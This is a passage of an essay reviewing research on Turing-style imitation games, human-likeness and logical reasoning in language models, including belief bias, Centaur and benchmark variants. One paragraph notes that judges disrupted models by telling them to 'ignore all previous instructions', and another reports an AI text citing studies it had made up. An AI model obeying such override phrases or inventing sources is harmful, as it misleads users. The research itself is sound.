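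The two rows for GPT-4.5 are the most useful comparison for the question of reasoning. The model was the same in both, and Jones and Bergen assigned machines to games at random, so the extra instructions must have raised its score from 36% to 73%. Advice to be shy and use slang is unlikely to have doubled the model's ability to draw inferences. It had that ability, whatever its extent, in both conditions, so the score depended mostly on something else.

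The low scores are just as uninformative about reasoning. With the basic instructions, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges, but it would be wrong to conclude that the two are about equally good at reasoning.

Jones and Bergen argue that the persona does not undermine the pass, because every machine, including ELIZA, needs some instructions, and a language model with none would simply identify itself as an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that these systems can pass as human. But people contributed to the pass, since the researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the study, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

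Because five-minute games are short, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. In 396 games with the same persona, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. The conversations contained nearly three times as many messages as before, so the earlier result was probably not due to the short time limit.

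### What the judges asked and noticed

Turing imagined a judge who would ask about sonnets, arithmetic and chess, but these judges mostly made small talk. They asked about the witness's day or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, emotions, humour and experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, a category that includes questions about current events. Because most judges never asked for an inference, the results are weak evidence about whether the machine can make one.

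The judges' reasons for their verdicts follow the same pattern. The most common reasons were about linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or more "humanly" language, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many judges reported only a feeling.

Some judges took ignorance or error as a sign of humanity. One chose a witness for not knowing "something that any AI should know", and another chose one for making an error. Verdicts of this kind were among the most accurate, because modern language models know far more than most people do. Turing expected judges to treat wrong answers as evidence of a human, and said that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes. A machine that reasons well therefore has to hide that ability to pass the test.

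The judges whom ELIZA fooled often reasoned in a similar way. Jones and Bergen expected the ELIZA effect, and some judges may have been gullible. Others chose ELIZA because it did not behave like the AI they knew. "I don't think AI would be so rude," one explained. These judges had learned to expect politeness and fluency from machines, so an old program that had neither seemed more like a person to them, though they did not overestimate its intelligence.

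The judges' most popular questions were not the most effective. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the models' training data contain so much writing about both. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or used a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

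Jones and Bergen consider the objection that the models passed through superficial tricks of style. They reply that such tricks cannot fully explain the result, because in a three-party game the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it at least half the time. This requirement makes the test demanding, but it does not establish which qualities the judges are comparing. If a judge goes by slang and punctuation, the witness whose slang and punctuation are more convincing will win. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest reading the game as a test of humanlikeness instead of intelligence, and the rest of their evidence supports that reading.

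### Why other tests reached the opposite verdict

Jones and Bergen cite other experiments, three-party tests of older language models, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. The age of the models is one likely reason, but researchers who try to follow Turing strictly also have to settle many details that he left vague. He did not say whether the judges should be experts, how well the participants should know each other, or what they should gain by winning. In some passages of Turing's paper, the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman. That version may be harder for the judge because both witnesses are lying, whereas the human witnesses in Jones and Bergen's games only had to be themselves.

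A much larger project shows how far such choices can change the result. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 imitation tests with 1,916 human judges. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. Most of the tests used finished material, but one part was a live game on a mobile app, in which a judge questioned a person and the model GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time, even when the researchers asked the human witnesses to imitate an AI.

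Some of the clues had nothing to do with thinking. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question and said it was an artificial intelligence program. The human witnesses typed on phones, so their messages differed from the machine's in length and timing, even though the researchers had added delays and word limits to hide the difference. GPT-3.5 also revealed that it was a machine by discussing advanced chemistry and physics with ease, whereas Turing's critics had thought a lack of ability would expose a machine.

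Zhang and colleagues repeated the game with Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards turned off. Over 188 trials, the judges were no longer always right in conversations of up to eight exchanges, although they improved as the conversation went on. Llama 3 70B also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain all of the change. But a model that identifies itself as an AI will fail any test of imitation, and that failure isn't evidence that it can't reason.

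These experiments do not really contradict each other. In Jones and Bergen's games, newer models passed when they were given a persona that suited the game and ordinary people judged them for a few minutes. The same models did not reliably pass without the persona, so their conversational style mattered a great deal. Style probably mattered in Zhang and colleagues' first live game too. That game used GPT-3.5, an older model trained to disclose that it was an AI, and it sometimes told the judge so outright.

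### A difference in the text, or in the judge

If a judge cannot tell a machine's answers from a person's, there may be no difference to find, or the judge may have missed one. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They use "encoding" for the information a text contains about its source, and "readout" for what a judge extracts from the text.

The researchers collected answers to the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how people understand other minds. Its short stories are about deception, irony, persuasion and misunderstanding. The researchers then showed judges a story with two answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Some judges had to find the human answer and others the AI one. More than 3,800 people were judges, and the GPT models judged the same kind of pairs.

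A simple percentage of correct choices can mislead if a judge has a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. Zhao and colleagues therefore used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates such habits from the ability to tell the answers apart. In its basic form,

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is how often the judge picks the first answer when it is right, and F is how often the judge picks it when it is wrong. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A judge who picks the first answer equally often in both cases gets a d′ of 0. One who picks it 84% of the time when it is right and 16% when it is wrong gets about 2. A negative d′ means the judge tends to choose the wrong answer.

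| Judges | Source of the AI answers | d′ when finding the AI answer | d′ when finding the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to recognise than GPT-4's, and barely beat chance when picking out the human answer. But GPT-5, judging the same kind of pairs, could tell the answers apart very well, so the human judges' results alone don't show that GPT-5 answers these questions almost exactly as people do.

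Zhao and colleagues also measured the information in the text directly. They trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, on features such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to human ones, but they still contained plenty of information about their source, which the human judges mostly failed to use.

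The features that distinguished the machines' answers from people's were fairly trivial. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive and had fewer typos. For GPT-5, length mattered much less, while punctuation and typos mattered more. GPT-4 did badly at finding the human answer because it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually its own. None of these features has much to do with whether an answer correctly explains why a character in a story told a lie.

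For this reason, the classifier's success is not evidence against reasoning in GPT-5. Two people can reason equally well and still use commas differently. The study counts against the specific argument that because people can't tell the difference, there is no difference, and so the machine must have answered as a person would.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between human judges and simple programs. In their main tests, people saw a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. The researchers summarised each set of results as

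detectability = ½ [p(H|H) + p(M|M)],

where p(H|H) is the proportion of human answers that judges correctly called human, and p(M|M) the proportion of machine answers that they correctly called machine-made. A judge who learns nothing from the answers gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. People scored 0.57 on captions for images, 0.53 on word associations and 0.57 on conversations.

People recognised 67% of the human captions and 46% of the machine ones. A simple classifier recognised 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones, even though it never saw the images. But it had a lot of training, and when the researchers limited this to the small number of examples on which people had received feedback, people did better at captions. The results therefore don't prove that human judges are hopeless, but the judges did overlook signals that were there. In the conversations, the chatbot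 Blenderbot was the hardest machine for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier.

The captions also allowed a comparison between imitation and quality. Standard captioning scores measure how well a program's descriptions match those written by people. A model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP, yet judges more often took BLIP's captions for human work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitation and ordinary performance are distinct. Captioning scores don't measure reasoning, so this result bears on it only indirectly, but it shows that the most human-seeming system need not be the best, even on one narrow task.

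### Judging an argument by its supposed author

The judges in these experiments were asked who wrote something. Asking them directly whether an argument is good might work better, but their beliefs about the author may affect that judgement too.

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked people to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person, without telling them which was which. One group had received some instruction in logical reasoning beforehand. Both groups rated the AI text lower on average. The group with instruction gave it 3.46 and the human text 3.78, while the other group gave them 3.56 and 4.20. The difference was statistically significant only in the group without instruction. At least 90% of each group correctly guessed which text was the AI's.

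The participants' reasons are more revealing than their ratings. Those who preferred the AI text praised its clear structure and its use of evidence, including cited studies that the AI had made up. Those who preferred the human text complained that the same AI text had no examples or real reasoning. People who rated the AI text higher were also more likely to describe AI writing in general as logical, while those who rated it lower thought AI struggles with logic.

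Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions about AI shaped the ratings. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. It used only one text of each kind, and the human one may have been better argued. Nearly everyone recognised the AI text, so a participant who found it weak could have formed a low opinion of AI writing during the experiment. To measure the effect of participants' beliefs about the author, the researchers would have had to vary those beliefs, and they did not.

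*A moral Turing test*, a series of experiments listed by Google DeepMind, comes closer. Participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said how far they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% correct. Participants were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. They showed no overall preference for human-written justifications, and in especially difficult moral cases they favoured those written by the model.

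This is better evidence of a bias against AI, because the quality of machine writing cannot explain why people also disagreed with human writing that they took for a machine's. But disliking an argument may also lead people to decide that a machine wrote it. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs and benefits, and perhaps they expected an AI to argue like that. An experimenter could settle this by showing everyone the same argument, labelled "human" or "AI" at random.

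A bias like this would matter for any evaluation that relies on people's impressions of how well a machine argues, because judges could reject a valid argument just because they think it came from an AI. Judges can also be too generous, as the invented studies show. The instruction in logic seems to have helped a little. Those who received it gave reasons closer to the actual logic of the texts, and the gap between their two ratings was half as large.

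### Substitutability

Jones and Bergen say that the Turing test fundamentally measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. This matters in itself because such a system could take over work that consists of brief exchanges of messages, or impersonate people for fraud or political persuasion. Their results support the claim for chats of five to fifteen minutes between strangers, but do not show that a model could keep up the pretence for days with someone who knew the person it was replacing.

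Even as a measure of human-likeness, the test depends heavily on the judge. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own mental models of people and of AI, so they could have picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time because it fit their idea of a person better than the human witnesses did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

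Real people often fail to match that mental model. When Zhang and colleagues showed judges conversations between two humans, the judges called them human only 64% of the time. They called conversations between two copies of Blenderbot human 67% of the time.

Whether a machine passes also depends on what the judge knows. The undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's experiments were better at spotting machines than the Prolific participants, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. In one of Zhang and colleagues' vision tests, judges had to decide whether a pattern of eye movements over a picture came from a person or a program. As a check, the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, and the judges were right only 50% of the time. A program can pass when people have no experience of judging a task and so don't know what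 to look for.

Experimenters could use the same live format to study reasoning. Judges would need to ask questions whose answers depend on inference, change the premises in follow-up questions, and grade the replies for correctness. They would no longer need to guess which witness was human.

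## Experiments with reasoning tests made for people: shared errors and logical validity

Psychologists' tests of reasoning always require an inference, which the judges in Turing-style games rarely asked for. Many test items have both a logically correct answer and a record of how people answered, so researchers can give a machine the same items and score its answers separately for validity and for resemblance to people's answers.

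### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard's *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983) measured how much people judge an argument by its logic and how much by whether they believe its conclusion. They gave 24 students four passages of about 80 words each, written like articles on current affairs. Each passage contained the premises of a syllogism, an argument that draws one conclusion from two premises. The students had to assume the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Half the arguments were valid, and half of both the valid and the invalid arguments had a believable conclusion.

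Two of the arguments had the same premises, which in slightly simpler words were:

> No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap.

If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, though most people doubt its conclusion. Concluding from the same premises that some addictive things are not cigarettes is invalid, because both premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world. But people find this conclusion believable because they know of other addictive things.

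The table gives the percentage of participants who accepted each kind of argument in three experiments. The last two rows show imaginary respondents, added for comparison.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
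| Perfect logician | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone who goes only by belief | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity still affected their answers, mainly when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may uncritically accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree.

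The later experiments ruled out some less interesting explanations. In the second experiment, one group saw the premises without a passage and another did not have to explain its answers, but both showed the bias. The bias remained in the third, where the instructions stressed that the answer should be "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically. Each participant in that experiment judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. Logic and belief therefore seem to have competed within each student, and the students did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people.

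A simple measure of human-likeness is the average gap between a respondent's four acceptance rates and the students'. In the first experiment, the gap is 40.5 percentage points for the perfect logician and 17.5 for the person who goes only by belief. The second respondent is much more like the students, despite ignoring the premises and getting half the answers wrong. That respondent is also closer to the students in the other two experiments, though the difference is small in the second.

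### The same bias in earlier language models

Almost forty years later, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford looked for this pattern in language models. Their paper, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), studied all the ways a problem's subject matter affects how well someone handles its logic, including belief bias. These are called content effects. The team wrote new problems, so that models could not have memorised them, and in 2023 gave the same problems to nearly a thousand people. They tested Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded.

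The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models did well, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, people and every model were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions or invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. As in 1983, the main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

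The hardest task was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", although the logic is identical. The models also tended to do better with realistic rules.

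Critics had argued that language models were not really reasoning, because their accuracy depended on things like how common a number was in their training data. Lampinen and colleagues replied that content affects human reasoning too, and proposed that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both. This is a good reply to anyone who cites a bias to deny that a model reasons but would excuse the same bias in a person. It does not make the bias evidence for reasoning, since an imaginary person who judged arguments only by whether they believed the conclusions, and not by logic, would show the strongest bias.

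### Fourteen newer models

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on 160 syllogisms. The researchers wrote 40 arguments and made three variants of each by replacing the terms with invented words such as "blargs", reversing the order of the premises, or both. Each model had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed and "incorrect" if it did not. Logic and belief agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid one has an unbelievable conclusion, and conflict otherwise.

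| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96.0 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
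| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9 | 95.0 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4 | 75.5 | 83.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7 | 86.3 | 58.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 85.3 | 53.6 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 61.7 | 75.4 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 70.6 | 57.7 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9 | 62.0 | 41.2 | 41.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, scored 82.0% when logic and belief agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted. The students in the first 1983 experiment scored 92% and 27%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. A measure of human-likeness based on these two scores would rank Llama far above Gemini, although Gemini is much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

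Llama's scores were roughly the same as the students', but this was partly an accident of the scoring, and Llama made different mistakes. Poddar and colleagues counted every conclusion with invented words as unbelievable, so most of the arguments where logic and belief "agree" are invalid. From their counts, a program with no beliefs that always answered "incorrect" would score 78% on those arguments and 26% on the ones where logic and belief conflict. Llama 3.2 3B was close to such a program, accepting only 16.2% of the valid arguments. The students' typical mistake was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which 92% of them did in the first experiment. The published figures imply that Llama accepted at most about 8% of such arguments.

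The same imbalance probably explains the two exceptions, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next Instruct, which did better when logic and belief conflicted. Both tended to accept too many arguments, and a program that always answered "correct" would score 22% when logic and belief agreed and 74% when they conflicted.

Poddar and colleagues also marked the same answers against believability, treating the answer "correct" as a judgement that the conclusion was believable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9%, and they took such scores as a sign that strong models struggle with plausibility. But the prompts asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. A perfect judge of validity would score 51% on this set of arguments, so Gemini's score is about what a model should get if it does the assigned task well.

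### A cleaner comparison

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) avoided these problems in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* by using only real words and reporting each kind of argument separately. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premises, with terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". They tested each model twice, once answering directly and once writing a chain of thought first. The next table shows their results for two models, converted to acceptance rates. The last column gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the students' rates in the first 1983 experiment.

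| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Accuracy | Gap from students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 | 82% | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 | 87% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 | 95% | 35 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 97% | 37 |

When they answered directly, both models showed a recognisable belief bias. They rejected many valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and Qwen2.5 also accepted a third of the invalid arguments with believable ones. Using a chain of thought removed most of this bias. Across these four results, the more accurate the models' answers were, the less they resembled the students' answers. The students judged different arguments, so the sizes of the gaps are only approximate, but the order is the same with the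 figures from the other two 1983 experiments.

By 2026 researchers had turned resistance to this bias into a competition. A shared task at SemEval, an annual series of contests in language technology, ranked systems on judging syllogisms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the entries, gives the scoring rule as

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE is the content effect, the degree to which believability sways a system's answers. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy as its score, while a content effect of 1 on the contest's scale would cut the score by about 41%. The contest thus penalises a system for one of the traits that would make it resemble people.

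*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes another entry, which uses a language model only to translate each statement into logical notation. A separate program, Prover9, then works out whether the conclusion follows. Prover9 has no information about cigarettes or dogs, so a conclusion's believability cannot affect its result. If the translation is right, the system's verdict is about as trustworthy as a verdict on a syllogism can be, even though nothing about its method is human.

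### Whether shared errors show shared processes

Models can resemble people in more than an overall bias. Lampinen and colleagues found that models tended to fail on the same individual problems as people, even among problems of the same type. On the two easier tasks, the models were also less confident about problems that took people longer. Someone might conclude that models and people were carrying out similar steps.

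Lampinen and colleagues offer two other explanations, both based on the text that models learn from. The first is that a model may have learned the mistake from people's writing, as with the argument about fading roses. The second is that a model develops the bias without copying any argument. Most of what people write is believable, so a system that predicts text will do better if it favours believable statements, just as people usually do better by trusting what they know. On the second explanation, models and people have adapted to similar conditions, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

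Training a model on text without people's fallacies could help distinguish the two explanations. The bias should shrink greatly if copying causes it, but survive if the cause is the believability of the text. Lampinen and colleagues call for experiments that alter the training data but did not run any. A later section covers evidence from inside the models, which bears more directly on how the bias arises.

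The resemblance is also incomplete. On the Wason task, people tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often and more often chose a card that could not test the rule, such as the F card. Lampinen and colleagues think this may reflect different processes, but they caution that the models' errors depended somewhat on how the answers were scored.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar mixture of likenesses to people and differences from them. They tested inferences about obligation ("you must, so you may") and matching inferences about knowledge ("it is certain, so it is possible"). Content affected the models' accuracy on both, as it does in people. But psychologists generally hold that people find obligations easier to reason about, and the models were not consistently better at them. If models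 used the specialised process for obligations that some psychologists attribute to people, they should have shown that advantage.

A shared error is therefore weak evidence that people and models share a process. A different pattern of errors is somewhat better evidence that their processes differ, provided that they had the same task. In the Wason experiment the tasks were slightly different, because people clicked on cards and could change their minds, while models had to give both cards at once.

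### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

In all these experiments, the models resembled people as a by-product of training for something else. Researchers trained the language model Centaur, by contrast, specifically to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its training data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). Researchers usually write a separate cognitive model, a small set of equations, for each kind of task. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, reports that Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments.

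Centaur's developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition. Pirolli says they softened that claim when the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Critics accept that Centaur predicts human behaviour well, but doubt that it does so by representing the tasks as people do.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by removing information. In one of their four tasks, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, pressing one key to accept a tree and another to reject it, and gradually learn which trees grow where. Centaur normally reads the instructions and a record of what the participant saw and chose, and then predicts the next choice. Liu and Ding tried three alternatives:

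- They deleted the instructions but kept the record.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or the misleading instruction. Given only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices and that, when they removed the history of choices,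 it fell behind the cognitive models on some other tasks.

The misleading instruction is the least convincing of these tests. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record shows that the participant does not always press J, so a good predictor should predict that the participant will keep disobeying. The test with only the keys is harder to dismiss, because it leaves no task to understand. It shows that a system can beat the cognitive models without any information about what people are choosing between, so beating them is not evidence that it understands the task. But Centaur did significantly better with the full text in every comparison, so it was using more than the keys when the full text was available.

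When the Centaur paper came out, Marcel Binz, who led the project, argued that the model must have picked up something important about human cognition. His argument drew on an earlier study, described in The New York Times (2025), in which volunteers watched two players in games like Rock, Paper, Scissors. The volunteers learned to predict human players but struggled when an equation generated the moves, and Binz said that Centaur showed the same difference. This suggests that Centaur learned regularities specific to people. But those could include habits of repeating and alternating, so the argument does not answer Xie and Zhu.

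Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's choices accurately, but its behaviour systematically diverges from theirs when it generates the choices itself. During prediction, Centaur is given what the real person did on each earlier turn, which keeps its predictions close to that person's behaviour.

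*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes a more philosophical objection. People in the 160 experiments did many different tasks, but Centaur only ever did one, completing a story about someone in an experiment. On this view, success across many experiments does not make Centaur a general model of the mind. This seems right about the task, but it leaves open what Centaur has to work out to complete the stories. Completing a story about someone solving a problem may require solving the problem, just as a novelist may have to solve the crime to write a convincing detective.

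This dispute is not about logical validity. A perfect version of Centaur would correctly predict that nine out of ten students accept the invalid argument about cigarettes. Its score would measure how accurately it predicts people's answers, even if it never drew a valid inference about cigarettes itself.

### When the human answer is also the right one

Unlike the syllogism experiments, *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where validity and human-likeness do not diverge. The researchers collected 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on commonsense judgements about physical events, causes, other minds and blame, and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured how closely each model matched people by R², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's, which is 1 when one set of averages perfectly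 predicts the other.

| Material | Best model | One half of the human participants against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched human responses more closely, but this fit improved much more slowly than scores on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, which came close to perfect over the same period. Poor data are unlikely to explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new human averages fitted the original ones with an R² of 0.84, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an R² of 0.62.

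They also asked whether models differ from people because they reason better. Only 11 of the experiments had published accuracy scores. On these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The higher Gemini's accuracy was relative to people's, the closer its answers tended to be to theirs (r = 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.93).

This is compatible with the results on syllogisms, because Wu and colleagues chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible. To resemble people, a model has to give the answer most people give, even when that answer is wrong, as it was for the invalid argument about cigarettes. Human-likeness therefore indicates logical validity only to the extent that people are right, and an evaluator can check that only by also scoring the answers against logic.

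### When human-likeness is the right target

Most of the CogGym experiments have no correct answer. Participants judge, for example, how much blame someone deserves when several people contributed to an accident, or what an ambiguous remark means. Wu and colleagues argue that human-likeness is especially worth studying in such cases, and mention uses such as trying out an experiment on a model before recruiting people. A model that reasons better than people do is poorly suited to understanding or predicting them. A psychologist simulating the 1983 students should therefore use Qwen2.5 without a chain of thought.

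Even then, matching people's answers may not be enough. In *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider language models that stand in for citizens in simulated policy debates. In one of their examples, models playing rural residents, planners and low-income renters all end up supporting the same subsidy for flood insurance. Each speaks plausibly about fairness, but none mentions the risk that people will lose their homes. A planner who relied on the simulation would expect agreement that real residents might not give.

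Li and colleagues want simulated people to revise their views when their assumptions change, as real people would. For example, a simulated resident who opposes surveillance cameras might be asked to suppose that the community ran them. They say that most current models just paraphrase their earlier position. Li and colleagues accept the objection that real people are often inconsistent and make up reasons afterwards, but reply that a simulation should reproduce how people arrive at contradictory views and when they hold on to them. Like a test of dependence on inference, their test involves changing a premise and checking whether the answer changes. However, the new answer is judged against what a person would think, which need not be what follows logically.

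## Experiments that change the test questions

Researchers can change the questions in a test to see whether a model's answers depend on inference. A simple example is "Mia fills 4 boxes with 6 pencils each. How many pencils does she pack?" The answer is 24. The table shows three ways to change this question.

| Change | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omar packs the boxes instead of Mia | 24 | None in particular |
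| An extra sentence mentions that 5 of the pencils are red | 24 | 19, from subtracting the 5 |
| Each box holds 7 pencils | 28 | 24, the answer to the original question |

The first two changes leave the correct answer the same, while the third alters it. An experimenter needs both kinds, because a system that always answers 24 would get the first two right. Some variants should also call for a different operation, because a system that multiplies the first two numbers in any question and ignores everything else would get all three right.

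### Contamination and shortcuts

Testing a model on variants can expose two weaknesses of a fixed set of questions. The model's training data may contain the questions, which is called contamination, or the questions may contain a shortcut, an unintended pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, point to possible contamination in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, an annual contest. People scored higher on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 exams were easier, but language models scored lower on them. This pattern would be expected if the models' training data included the 2024 questions but not the 2025 ones, though a comparison of only two years can't prove that.

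A model may be able to answer a question it has never seen by piecing together an answer from similar questions and their answers, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data would not prevent this, so researchers often look for variants unlike anything the model is likely to have read.

Psychologists had to deal with shortcuts long before AI researchers did. Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet that kept failing to climb a hill. In one episode a second puppet pushed it up, and in another a third puppet pushed it down. Nearly all the infants later reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful individuals. In 2012 a second group noticed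 that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, but never bounced in the other episode. When they made it bounce only after being pushed down, the infants preferred the puppet that had pushed it down. When it bounced in both episodes, the infants chose each puppet about half the time.

The first group replied that the new version had made it harder for infants to see what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a repetition of the original study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The reply still raised a real difficulty, because a changed test can differ from the original in more ways than its designer intended. A dispute about language models and analogies centres on the same difficulty.

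### Letter strings in a new alphabet

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or outperformed people on most of their analogy problems. Some of the problems used letter strings. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? The natural answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

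The ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet, and so do puzzles of this kind. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore gave GPT-3 and a group of people similar problems with a made-up alphabet, which they wrote out in full at the start of each question:

> xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

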